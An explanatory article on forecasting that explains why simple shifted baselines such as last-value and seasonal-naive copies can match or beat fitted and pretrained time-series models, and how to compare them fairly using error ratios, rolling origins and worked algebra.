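# Simple shifted baselines in forecasting: why they can beat fitted models, and how to make the comparison fair

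## What a shifted baseline is and how a model is compared with it

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a currency's daily price or a building's hourly electricity use. A shifted baseline forecasts a series by reusing its earlier values. For example, it forecasts that tomorrow's exchange rate will equal today's, or that electricity use at 3 p.m. tomorrow will equal use at 3 p.m. today. It has no parameters, which are adjustable numbers estimated from data, whereas a fitted model can have anywhere from two or three to hundreds of millions. Forecasters use shifted baselines mostly to judge fitted models, since a fitted model that forecasts no better than copied past values isn't worth the expense.

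The forecast origin is the moment someone makes a forecast, and only data available by then may be used. The horizon is the number of time steps from the origin to the time being forecast. For a share price with one value per trading day, a forecast of Monday's closing price made on Friday evening has a horizon of one step.

The largest fitted models in the field are pretrained forecasters, also called time-series foundation models. Developers train such a neural network once on a huge collection of series, and users then apply it to new series without further training. Google Research released a current example, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. According to Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, it has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than one trillion time points from Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, a public benchmark's training collection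 and artificial series. The network takes in past values in blocks of 32 and produces a range of likely values for each future step, with the median as its single best forecast. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) writes that the real change is operational, because an organisation can now apply one network to a new dataset without training or choosing a model. He sees no demonstration yet that forecasts in general have become more accurate.

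On some series these networks do no better than a copy of a recent value. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ran thirteen methods on 29 daily exchange rates from the European Central Bank, forecasting 14 steps from 1 January 2026. They scored each method by MASE, an average error scaled by the error of a simple copying forecast on the earlier data; lower is better. Copying the value from seven steps back scored 2.405, and TimesFM-3 scored 2.418. Chronos-Bolt Base, an Amazon network with 205 million parameters according to *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), scored 2.501. An LSTM, a neural network trained on the exchange rates themselves, scored 2.859. Amazon's newer Chronos-2 scored slightly better than the copy, at 2.390. Their statistical test found no significant difference between any of the thirteen methods, even though the copy has no parameters.

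Copying only the latest value works just as well on some series. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable change that averages zero. Chronos-2's average absolute error on these series was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. The researchers then gave Chronos-2 a second input series, the same random walk moved earlier in time, which contained the values it had to forecast. The ratio fell only to 0.98.

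These results don't mean that pretrained forecasters are weak in general. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study they won five of the seven groups of series, and on daily Wikipedia page views TimesFM-3 scored 0.689 against 1.080 for copying the value from a week earlier. The two questions are why a forecast with no fitted parameters can match or beat a model with many, and when the baseline's win or loss is meaningful. A model can win because the copied value was so badly chosen that almost any method would beat it, and a copy can win because it used a value that the model never received. Both happen in business forecasting as well as in research. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on repeating the last value.

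### The simple forecasts and their formulas

In this example, quarterly sales, in thousands of units, are 20, 24, 21 and 23 in the first year and 25, 24, 32 and 30 in the second. The forecast origin, $T$, is the end of the first year. The value at time $t$ is $y_t$, and $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}$ is the forecast of the value $h$ steps after $T$, using data up to $T$. Here $T=4$, and $h$ runs from 1 to 4. The formulas below are the standard ones, as in the University of New Mexico's lecture slides *The forecasters' toolbox*.

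The last-value forecast repeats the latest known value over the whole horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = y_T$$

It is also called the naive, no-change, persistence or random-walk forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that its one-step forecasts, when plotted, are the series itself shifted one step later. The line stays close to the actual values, so a chart of forecasts against actuals shows very little about how well a model forecasts. On a series close to a random walk, a complex model's line will usually trail the actuals in the same way.

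The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. With $m$ steps in a season (4 for quarterly data, 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle),

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = y_{T+h-m(k+1)}$$

where $k$ is the whole-number part of $(h-1)/m$. The $k$ is there for horizons longer than a season. An hourly forecast 30 steps ahead cannot copy the value from 24 hours before its target, because that value lies six hours after the origin, still in the future. So $k$ becomes 1 and the formula steps back 48 hours instead. With $m=1$ the formula reduces to the last-value forecast.

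The drift forecast starts from the last value and adds the average past change for every step of the horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = y_T + \frac{h}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1}) = y_T + h\,\frac{y_T-y_1}{T-1}$$

The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the forecast extends the straight line through the first and last observations. Drift is a borderline case of a shifted baseline because it estimates the slope of that line from the data, though very crudely.

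The historical mean is a simple baseline but not a shifted one. It averages everything up to the origin and forecasts that average for every future step:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t$$

An average blends all past values into one level, so none is carried forward unchanged. A new observation barely changes a long average but completely replaces the last-value forecast. At the end of the first year of sales, the four methods give these forecasts for the second year.

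| | Quarter 5 | Quarter 6 | Quarter 7 | Quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Seasonal-naive | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Drift | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Historical mean | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Actual sales | 25 | 24 | 32 | 30 |

Drift comes closest here because sales happened to keep rising. With other numbers the order could change, so the simple forecast a model has to beat depends on the series.

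### Average error and the error ratio

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, $e = y - \hat{y}$. Positive and negative errors would cancel in a plain average, so forecasters average either their absolute values or their squares. Over $n$ forecasts, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2$$

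MAE is the average size of the errors, in the units of the series. MSE gives more weight to large errors but is harder to interpret because its units are squared, according to teaching notes from the University of Houston. Many studies therefore report its square root, the RMSE.

In the sales example, the forecaster now makes a one-step forecast at the end of each quarter, so each last-value forecast is the previous quarter's sales. An imaginary fitted model forecasts the same four quarters from the same origins.

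| Quarter | Actual | Last-value forecast | Error | Model's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| 6 | 24 | 25 | −1 | 27 | −3 |
| 7 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 30 | 32 | −2 | 33 | −3 |

The last-value forecast has an MAE of (2 + 1 + 8 + 2)/4 = 3.25 and an MSE of (4 + 1 + 64 + 4)/4 = 18.25. The model has an MAE of 3.5 and an MSE of 13.

The error ratio divides the model's average error by the baseline's on the same forecasts, so a ratio below 1 means the model is better. By absolute error the ratio in the example is 3.5/3.25 = 1.08, so the model does worse than repeating last quarter's value. By squared error it is 13/18.25 = 0.71, so the model does clearly better. The two ratios disagree because of one quarter, when the value jumped to 32. That quarter supplies 64 of the 73 points in the baseline's total squared error, and the model happened to miss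 it by less. The model was further off in every other quarter. An error ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average it uses.

Published comparisons routinely use this ratio, often under another name. In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of three pretrained forecasters by the seasonal-naive error on 187 industrial tasks. TimesFM-3's overall ratio was 0.713, meaning its error was roughly 29 percent below the baseline's. But the ratio varied widely by data source, from 0.354 on sensors in a metro train's compressed-air unit, where the model cut the error by almost two thirds, to 0.924 on offshore drilling data, where it cut the error by only about 8 percent.

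Weather forecasters subtract the ratio from 1 and call the result a skill score. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse. In finance the same quantity is called out-of-sample R², and the reference is usually the historical mean. *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reported a median R² of 0.624 for deep-learning models on basis spreads, the small price gaps between closely related financial contracts. That is a squared-error ratio of about 0.38. For returns on assets such as stocks, bonds and currencies, the median was −0.029, a ratio just above 1, and no family of methods improved on the historical mean for these returns.

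### Fixed and rolling origins

The earlier table of sales forecasts uses fixed-origin evaluation, in which all four remaining quarters are forecast at once from the end of quarter 4. The later table uses rolling-origin evaluation, which some authors call time-series cross-validation. Here the origin moves forward one quarter at a time, and each forecast uses everything known by then. The last-value forecast has an MAE of 4.75 in the fixed-origin version and 3.25 in the rolling one, but the gap reflects more than the choice of origin, because the fixed-origin version also forecasts further ahead.

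Even with the horizon fixed at two steps, the last-value forecast's error depends on the origin. From the end of quarter 4 the forecast misses by 2 and 1, an MAE of 1.5. From the end of quarter 5 the MAE is 4, and from the end of quarter 6 it is 7. The method and the series are the same each time, but the test window moves relative to the jump in quarter 7. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that when a test has only one origin, an outlier or a sudden change of level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Averaging over many origins reduces this effect.

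Svetunkov describes a typical design on a series of 25 observations. The forecaster fits the model to the first 15, forecasts three steps ahead, adds observation 16, refits, and repeats until the eighth and last origin at observation 22. This gives eight errors at each of the three horizons. On a short series, the eight origins can instead end at observation 24, but the last two then have fewer steps to forecast, so there are eight errors at one step, seven at two and six at three. The fitting data can grow with each origin or stay the same length by dropping the oldest observation each time. This choice doesn't affect a last-value forecast, which uses only the newest observation. Errors at different horizons are best kept separate, since most forecasts get worse further ahead. Hyndman's *tsCV*, an R function, returns them in a table with one column per horizon.

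Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, applied a growing-window version to the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. They trained on the 95 months to November 2024, forecast December, added December's actual rate to the training data, and repeated this for 18 months. Their main benchmark, the last-value forecast, was the previous month's rate each time. With rolling origins, the test data of one round become training data for the next, and Hewamalage and colleagues caution that a careless setup can let future values enter the fitting.

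Moghadasi and Ghaderi's exchange-rate result came from a single fixed origin. The European Central Bank quotes all its reference rates against the euro, so one sharp move in the euro during those 14 steps would have shifted all 29 series together. A dozen origins spread over a year would be better evidence than a dozen more currencies scored from the same day. The paper also wrongly describes every model in the test as older than 1 January 2026, although TimesFM-3 was released eight months after that date. This is a smaller problem, because any overlap between the network's training data and the test window would have helped the network, and it still did no better than the copy.

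## Why a forecast that fits nothing can beat a fitted model

Four separate causes can produce a result like TimesFM-3's tie with a copied value on the euro exchange rates. The past of the series may contain no useful information beyond its latest value. Estimating parameters adds error. A model may forecast changes that are too large given how weakly they correlate with the actual changes. The level of the series may shift, which makes a fitted average out of date. Simple algebra with squared errors explains all four.

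### On a random walk nothing beats the last value

Call the unpredictable changes in a random walk $\varepsilon$, and their variance, which is their average square, $\sigma^2$. After $h$ steps the series stands at

$$y_{T+h} = y_T + \varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h}$$

Now let a model forecast any number $f$ from the data up to $T$, and write $E$ for the average over everything that could happen next. The expected squared error is

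$$E(y_{T+h}-f)^2 = (y_T-f)^2 + h\sigma^2$$

The cross term is zero because the future changes average zero whatever the past looked like. The second term, $h\sigma^2$, is the same for every forecast. The first term is zero only when $f=y_T$, so the last value is the best forecast at every horizon, and any other forecast adds the square of its difference from $y_T$ to the expected squared error.

*Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) proves the result for any martingale, a series whose expected next value is always its present one. The changes need not be steady or independent, so the last value stays optimal even when calm and turbulent periods alternate, as they do in currency markets. For absolute error, the best forecast is the median outcome, which is also the last value if rises and falls of the same size are equally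 likely. Real prices are probably not exact martingales. Andreoletti notes that formal tests often reject a pure random walk, but that the predictable part of returns is weak and unstable, and mostly vanishes on new data.

A model can beat the last-value baseline on a random walk by luck. Suppose a model's forecasts differ from the last value by random noise, with a tenth of the standard deviation of the real changes. In the long run, its squared error is 1 percent higher than the baseline's. Over 50 one-step forecasts, however, chance shifts the comparison by about 3 percent in either direction, so the model wins about 36 tests in 100. Someone who tries ten such models on the same 50 forecasts will almost certainly find a winner. Over 1,000 forecasts, a single such model wins only about 6 times in 100. Hewamalage and colleagues say that any superiority over the last value on a random walk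 is pure chance, and that a large enough dataset should expose it. They count stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to random walks.

The floor of $h\sigma^2$ can also help detect leakage. It holds for every forecast that uses only the series' past, so a model whose error stays well below it over thousands of forecasts must be using other information. That could be a useful outside variable, or future values that leaked into the model's inputs or training data.

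### Estimation has a price

Most series are not exact random walks. Suppose that a series drifts back towards zero, slowly:

$$y_t = \varphi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

with $\varphi$ a little below 1. Someone who knew $\varphi$ would forecast $\varphi y_T$ and have an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. The last-value forecast ignores the pull towards zero, so its error is $\varepsilon_{T+1}-(1-\varphi)y_T$. Since $y_T$ has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$, the baseline's expected squared error is

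$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{(1-\varphi)^2}{1-\varphi^2}\right)=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}\right)$$

At $\varphi=0.99$ that is $1.005\,\sigma^2$. Perfect knowledge of the series would cut the squared error by only half a percent.

A fitted model has to estimate $\varphi$ from $n$ past observations. Its estimate misses the true value by a squared amount of about $(1-\varphi^2)/n$ on average, and the forecast multiplies that miss by $y_T$. The two factors of $1-\varphi^2$ cancel, which leaves an extra error of $\sigma^2/n$. Every further parameter adds about as much again, even if its true value is zero, so a model with $k$ estimated parameters has an expected squared error of roughly

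$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The baseline wins as long as $k/n$ exceeds $(1-\varphi)/(1+\varphi)$, which means until $n$ reaches $k(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$.

| $\varphi$ | Baseline's excess error | Observations needed, $k=1$ | Observations needed, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 19 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |

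With fewer than two thousand daily prices to fit (about eight years of trading), the ten-parameter model has a larger expected error than the baseline, even though only the model includes the true process. Formal tests for nested models, where one forecast is a special case of the other, correct for the error that estimating the extra parameters adds.

The $k/n$ rule is an approximation for a fixed $\varphi$ and a large $n$, and it usually understates the error added by estimating parameters when $\varphi$ is near 1. For a true random walk, *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) gives the expected squared error of the one-parameter model as $\sigma^2+2\sigma^2/n$, so the added error is twice the $\sigma^2/n$ given by the rule. The estimate of $\varphi$ improves faster on a random walk than on a stable series, but the forecast multiplies the error in that estimate by the level of the series,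 which tends to move further from zero over time. *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors* (Ing and Sin, 2006) proves that the factor of two also holds when the predictor is a different series that behaves like a random walk.

When $\varphi$ is near 1, the estimation error depends mainly on $n(1-\varphi)$, the sample size times the speed of reversion. *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root* (Hansen, 2010) derives this for a model that also fits an intercept and a linear trend. In units of $\sigma^2/n$, the average estimation error over the fitted sample is 3 when $\varphi$ is far from 1, matching the $k/n$ rule for three parameters, but 7.3 at $\varphi=1$. Imposing $\varphi=1$ reduces the model to the drift forecast, which has lower average error than the fitted model until $n(1-\varphi)$ reaches about 8.5. At $\varphi=0.99$ that takes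 about 850 observations, compared with about 400 under the $k/n$ rule. Hansen's curves for one-step forecasts have a similar shape.

The rule can either understate or overstate the error that estimation adds. Chan, Ing and Zhang (2019), in *Nearly Unstable Processes*, studied series whose noise is always positive, a common model for river flows, with a fitted intercept. Estimation adds a squared forecast error of $2\sigma^2/n$ for any fixed $\varphi$ below 1 and $4\sigma^2/n$ at exactly 1, but in a zone just below 1 the added error falls towards $\sigma^2/n$. A forecaster close to the boundary therefore can't work out the added error from the number of parameters.

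Hansen found that averaging the fitted forecast with the one that assumes $\varphi=1$ works better than testing whether $\varphi$ equals 1 and then picking one of them. Picking with the standard Dickey–Fuller test beats plain fitting only when $\varphi$ is extremely close to 1, and it does worse over most of the range he studied, sometimes much worse. His average gives the fitted model a weight of $1-2/F$, where $F$ measures how much the extra parameters improve the fit, and a weight of zero when $F$ is below 2. The average had lower risk than the fitted model across the whole range, by about 15 percent even at $n(1-\varphi)=20$.

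**Longer horizons raise both prices.** On a random walk, *Moment bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series* (2013), drawing on a result of Ing, Lin and Yu, puts the extra squared error of a one-parameter model fitted for horizon $h$ at about $2h^2\sigma^2/n$. The unavoidable error is $h\sigma^2$, so the relative price is $2h/n$. With 100 observations it is 2 percent one step ahead and 28 percent at 14 steps, if one trusts a large-sample formula at that length. Copying gets worse with the horizon too. Compared with a forecaster who knows $\varphi$, the last-value forecast has a squared-error ratio of

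$$\frac{2}{1+\varphi^h}$$

At $\varphi=0.99$ this ratio is 1.07 at 14 steps and 1.46 at 100 steps, and it approaches 2 as the horizon grows. So a forecaster who has 100 observations and can't tell $\varphi=0.99$ from $\varphi=1$ risks more by fitting a model than by copying the last value when forecasting daily data two weeks ahead. At 100 steps, copying adds much more error. Turner (2004) derived the boundary on which the two forecasts have equal expected squared error at each horizon, in *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)*.

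Rolling origins make the extra error from estimating parameters more visible, because the early origins have the least data. On a random walk, a refitted one-parameter model accumulates about $2\sigma^2\ln T$ of extra error over $T$ one-step forecasts, according to *Forecasting unstable processes*. For $T=1000$ that averages 1.4 percent per forecast, compared with 0.2 percent at the final origin. A model with $p$ past values as inputs accumulates $(p+1)\sigma^2\ln T$ on such a series, or $(p-1)\sigma^2\ln T$ if the forecaster models the changes instead of the levels. However, imposing random-walk behaviour more often than the series warrants badly damaged long-term forecasts in the paper's simulations, and results on six Taiwanese economic series were mixed.

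Software usually has to choose the form of the model as well as estimate its parameters, and that choice also adds error. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from ARIMA processes, classical models that forecast from recent values and recent errors. They compared AutoARIMA, which chooses how many of each to include, with a version that was given the right numbers and only estimated the coefficients. For series of 24 observations from three non-seasonal processes, having to choose raised the error by 10 to 14 percent.

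The failure was much larger on seasonal data. AutoETS searches among exponential-smoothing models, which update a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern with every observation. Ebrahim and colleagues gave it two years of monthly data generated by an exponential-smoothing process. Its error (MASE) was 3.03, against 1.14 for the seasonal-naive forecast. The correct model was among its options, but with only two seasonal cycles of data, AutoETS never selected a seasonal model. The seasonal-naive forecast used the known period of 12 months and estimated nothing.

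The $k/n$ rule is little help in judging a pretrained forecaster, because its parameters aren't estimated from the series being forecast. TimesFM-3 scored 1.15 on those short series, level with the copy. A pretrained network can still do worse than a copy if it forecasts movements that don't happen.

### A forecast can be too large

Let $d=y_{T+h}-y_T$ be the actual change and $g$ the change that a model forecasts. Suppose that both average zero, that they correlate at $r$ (0 if unrelated, 1 if perfectly in step), and that the spread of $g$ is $s$ times the spread of $d$. The last-value forecast has $g=0$, so its squared error is $E(d^2)$. For the model,

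$$\frac{E(d-g)^2}{E(d^2)} = 1-2rs+s^2$$

The model gains $2rs$ by moving in the right direction and loses $s^2$ by moving at all. The ratio is below 1 only if $s<2r$, and it is lowest at $s=r$, where it equals $1-r^2$.

A correlation of $r=0.05$ is respectable for forecasts of market returns. At that correlation, if the forecast changes are a twentieth as large as the actual ones, so $s=0.05$, the ratio is $1-0.005+0.0025=0.9975$, and the model beats the baseline by a quarter of a percent. If they are half as large, so $s=0.5$, the ratio is $1-0.05+0.25=1.20$, and the model loses to the baseline by 20 percent. The two forecasts contain the same information, and under a normal distribution both get the direction right 51.6 percent of the time.

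A good forecast of a nearly unpredictable series looks almost flat on a chart, which people often mistake for a defect. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* that when a forecast is optimally scaled, its standard deviation divided by that of the actual values equals its correlation with them. The share of the variance that the past explains limits this correlation. If that share is 1 percent, no forecast based on the past can correlate above 0.10 with the actual values, so an optimally scaled one has at most a tenth of their standard deviation.

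Their main test used hourly returns of 1,000 US shares. A small neural network trained to minimise squared error produced forecasts with only 0.027 times the spread of the actual returns across shares. The correlation was 0.046, so the forecasts were even flatter than they should have been. The formula gives a ratio of about 0.998 for those two averages, nearly a tie with forecasting no change. When the same network was trained only to rank the shares correctly in each hour, the correlation rose to 0.124, but the forecasts had 25 times the spread of the returns and the squared error was nearly a thousand times larger. Training for both aims kept the better ranking, with a correlation of 0.126, but the forecasts still had 1.8 times the spread of the returns and more than three times the squared error of the nearly flat forecasts.

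So a model that ranks shares better can still have much larger errors than the last-value forecast. Those errors would matter to a trader who sets the size of a position by the size of the forecast, but not to one who only buys the top of the ranking and sells the bottom.

Wan and colleagues use "forecast collapse" for flat forecasts that also rank poorly. Their evidence from pretrained networks suggests that the flatness itself comes more from the series than from the network. They ran Chronos and TimesFM on 97 test configurations from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, and measured each one's predictability by how well a fixed set of fitted models did on it. Where those models explained at least 30 percent of the variance, both networks' forecasts had about three quarters of the spread of the actual values. In the six configurations where the fitted models explained less than 5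 percent, the networks' forecasts had under 6 percent of that spread. This pattern across datasets can't show that any single network's forecasts had the right spread.

Andreoletti examined the opposite failure, a network whose forecasts aren't flat enough. For example, a model might find the most similar stretch of history and copy whatever came next. On a random walk, the copied continuation is as large as the real one but unrelated to it, so $r=0$, $s=1$ and the ratio is 2. Andreoletti proves that such a model's expected squared error is at least twice the unavoidable error however much data it has, whereas a one-parameter model's excess error shrinks towards zero as the data grows. The proof covers models that reproduce their training data exactly, which a carefully trained network need not do.

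The experiment in the same paper suggests that a real network can come close. It used the euro–dollar rate, sampled every 30 seconds over 1,159 afternoon sessions. PatchTST, a neural network that reads a series in blocks, was trained on 811 of them and forecast 30 steps in each session. Its squared error was 1.71 times that of a one-parameter model that multiplies the last value by a constant, and PatchTST did worse on 92 percent of the test sessions. If its forecast movements were unrelated to what followed, a ratio of 1.71 means they were about 0.84 times as large as the real ones. Eight hundred sessions is a small training set for such a network, so the result is better evidence about fitting a flexible model to little data than about this kind of network in general.

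The same arithmetic gives a rough interpretation of Chronos-2's result on simulated random walks, where its absolute error was 1.02 times the baseline's. If the errors are roughly normal, its squared error was about 1.04 times the baseline's. Changes in a random walk are unpredictable, so $s^2=0.04$. The network's forecasts therefore moved about a fifth as much as the series did, and that movement only added error.

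A forecaster can correct an oversized forecast by multiplying every forecast change by $r/s$, which amounts to averaging the model with the last value. Hansen's weighted average does much the same thing. But $r$ and $s$ must be estimated, and a correlation of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero without several thousand forecasts, so the corrected forecast is often close to the last value anyway.

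### After a lasting break, the copy adapts at once

The three arguments so far assume that the series keeps following the same rules. Suppose instead that a series fluctuates around a constant level with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the level then jumps by $\Delta$ and stays there. The forecaster has $n$ observations, of which the latest $m$ come from after the jump. The historical mean now lies below the new level by $\Delta(1-m/n)$ if the jump was upward, so the expected squared errors are

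$$\text{mean: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)+\Delta^2\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^2, \qquad \text{last value: } 2\sigma^2$$

Without a break, the last-value forecast has nearly twice the squared error of the mean, because it carries the noise in the last value into the forecast. Now suppose the series jumps by $3\sigma$ after 100 observations. After one observation at the new level, the mean has a squared error of about $9.8\sigma^2$, while the last-value forecast is back at $2\sigma^2$. The mean needs about 200 more observations to catch up. Neither forecast predicts the jump itself, and the last-value forecast does better afterwards only if the jump lasts. If the jump is a single extreme value, the last-value forecast repeats it and is wrong a second time.

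A fitted straight line can forecast worse than a mean. If a series jumps to a new level halfway through the data and stays there, the least-squares line slopes upward through the whole sample. By the end, the line is too high by a quarter of the jump, and its forecasts keep rising.

Models that use recent values partly adapt to a shift in the mean. A model that reverts to an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ forecasts $\hat\mu+\varphi^h(y_T-\hat\mu)$. If the mean has jumped by $\Delta$ and $\hat\mu$ is still at the old level, this forecast misses the new level by $(1-\varphi^h)\Delta$ on average. With $\varphi=0.8$, the miss is a fifth of the jump one step ahead and almost nine tenths of it ten steps ahead, because the model keeps forecasting a return to the old level. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued that such shifts are a main cause of failed economic forecasts,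 and that simple methods that drop the estimated mean can therefore beat better-specified models.

*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* simulated breaks in the variables that drive a series. Adding irrelevant variables to the model increased forecast error much less than the break itself did. So when a break is large, the $k/n$ penalty for estimating parameters is a much smaller problem than the break.

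Flexible models can learn to behave like the shifted baseline. Demetrescu and Hassler (2013), in *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?*, studied models that forecast from many past values without modeling a break in the mean. As the data grow, the fitted coefficients sum to nearly 1, as in a random walk, and the forecasts move to the new level, so the user may never notice the break.

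In one simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, the series jumps by ten noise standard deviations 70 percent of the way through its history. TimesFM-3 had a mild advantage over the classical methods in single-number forecasts and a much clearer one in ranges. The classical methods' 80 percent intervals contained the outcome 97 to almost 100 percent of the time because the jump had inflated their noise estimates, while TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide. One of the classical methods was the last-value forecast, which moves to the new level at once but takes its error range from past changes, including the jump.

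### When fitting pays

Copying is still not a good general policy. In a series where each calendar month has a fixed level plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the seasonal-naive forecast copies last year's noise along with its level, so its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. Averaging the same month over $K$ years reduces this to $\sigma^2(1+1/K)$, which is 0.75 times the seasonal-naive error with two years of data and 0.625 times with four.

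Automatic software needs more data than that, but it does find the pattern. In Ebrahim and colleagues' study, AutoARIMA's error was about 0.89 on monthly series from a seasonal ARIMA process with eight years of history, while the seasonal-naive error on that process was never below 1.005. The averaging has to suit the series, though. The Theta method estimated one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, but the true pattern was drifting, so its error on the same process rose from 1.94 with four years of data to 4.16 with almost seventeen.

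The last value is the best forecast of a random walk only when the available information can't predict the next change. If an outside variable, such as a weather forecast or an order book, explains a share $q$ of the variance of the changes, the lowest possible expected squared error $h$ steps ahead falls from $h\sigma^2$ to $(1-q)h\sigma^2$, and a forecast that only copies past values can't reach it. A model still has to use the variable properly. Chronos-2 barely improved when it received a second series containing the values it had to forecast. TimesFM-3's error rose in seven of eight seasonal settings when Ebrahim and colleagues added the month of the year as an input.

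Fitting one model to $N$ similar series with $n$ observations each reduces the error from estimating its $k$ parameters. Estimation then raises the mean squared error by roughly $k/(nN)$ instead of $k/n$. At $\varphi=0.99$, a model with ten parameters and 200 observations adds 5 percent to the mean squared error through estimation, but its better fit removes only half a percent. Fitted to 50 such series together, it adds only 0.1 percent and beats the baseline. The reduction is smaller if the series move together, as exchange rates against the euro do, because fifty copies of the same shock carry little more information than one.

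However, pooling can't create a signal. Wan and colleagues' network for share returns learned from 1,000 shares and almost 20,000 hourly steps, yet was only as accurate as a forecast of no change. When they trained the same network in the same way on the trading volume of those shares, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual changes in volume and 0.39 times the spread of those changes. By the formula, its squared error was about 0.74 times that of a no-change forecast. Some of that gain may come from the daily pattern of trading, which repeating the value from the same hour yesterday would also capture.

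## What heavy-tailed noise changes

The arithmetic so far used only the variance of the noise, not its shape. Many real series are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than under a normal distribution. Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard example, falls more than five standard deviations from its centre about once in 300 observations, compared with about once in 1.7 million for normal noise.

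On series with heavy-tailed noise, the outcome of a comparison between copying and a fitted model depends even more on what the series does after an extreme value than on whether that value ruins the fitted model. Extreme values do sometimes ruin fitted models, and people often give this as the reason copying does well.

### Shocks that stay and shocks that pass

Statisticians call a lasting jump in a series a level shift and a temporary one an additive outlier, or spike. For example, an exchange rate jumps and stays near its new level when a government devalues its currency, whereas an electricity price jumps and then falls back when a power station fails for an hour.

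Exponential smoothing is a useful rival for the last-value forecast here. It keeps a running level $\ell_t$ and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t = w\,y_t + (1-w)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{t+h|t}=\ell_t$$

With $w=1$ this is the last-value forecast. With $w=0.2$ the level moves a fifth of the way to the new observation at each step, and an observation's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value after about ten steps.

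Suppose a series sits at zero with no noise, then jumps by $S$ and stays there. Both forecasts miss the jump. The last-value forecast is right from the next step on, so its squared errors add up to $S^2$. The smoothed forecast misses by $S$, $0.8S$, $0.64S$ and so on, and its squared errors add up to $S^2/(1-0.64)=2.78\,S^2$. After a one-step spike, the smoothed forecast does better. The last-value forecast misses the spike and then repeats it one step late, for a total of $2S^2$. The smoothed forecast rises only to $0.2S$, and its total is $1.11\,S^2$.

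| One shock of size $S$ | Squared error, last-value | Squared error, smoothing | Absolute error, last-value | Absolute error, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | $S^2$ | $2.78\,S^2$ | $S$ | $5S$ |
| Temporary change, fading 30% a step | $1.18\,S^2$ | $1.49\,S^2$ | $2S$ | $3.39S$ |
| Spike | $2S^2$ | $1.11\,S^2$ | $2S$ | $2S$ |

The middle row is the temporary change from the classification in Chen and Liu (1993), *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*. A temporary change keeps a fraction $\delta$ of its size at each step, so a spike has $\delta=0$ and a level shift has $\delta=1$. The last-value forecast's total squared error from the shock is $2S^2/(1+\delta)$. At $\delta=0.7$, the value Chen and Liu recommend for detecting temporary changes, this is about $1.18S^2$, which is closer to the $S^2$ of a level shift than to the $2S^2$ of a spike.

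If all shocks have the same size $S$, and a share $p$ of them are permanent while the rest are spikes, the last-value forecast has lower squared error than smoothing with weight $w$ when $p$ exceeds $2w/(1+w)$. For $w=0.2$, that threshold is one third. By absolute error, the last-value forecast is never worse than smoothing, because smoothing's total error is $S/w$ after a shift and $2S$ after a spike for any positive $w$, and the last-value forecast is the case $w=1$. Real series also have ordinary noise between the shocks, which smoothing averages out and the last-value forecast carries forward.

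The seasonal-naive forecast adapts much more slowly to a level shift. On hourly data with a daily cycle, it copies values from before the jump for a full day, so its squared errors add up to $24S^2$. A spike still adds only $2S^2$, because the forecast misses once when the spike occurs and again 24 hours later.

When a jump first appears, a forecaster can't tell from the data which kind it is. Chen and Liu prove that the estimated size of a shock at the last observation in a series is the same for every type of shock. The forecaster then has to rely on a probability $p$ that the jump will stay. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is $pS$. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the full jump $S$ if $p$ is above one half and zero if it is below.

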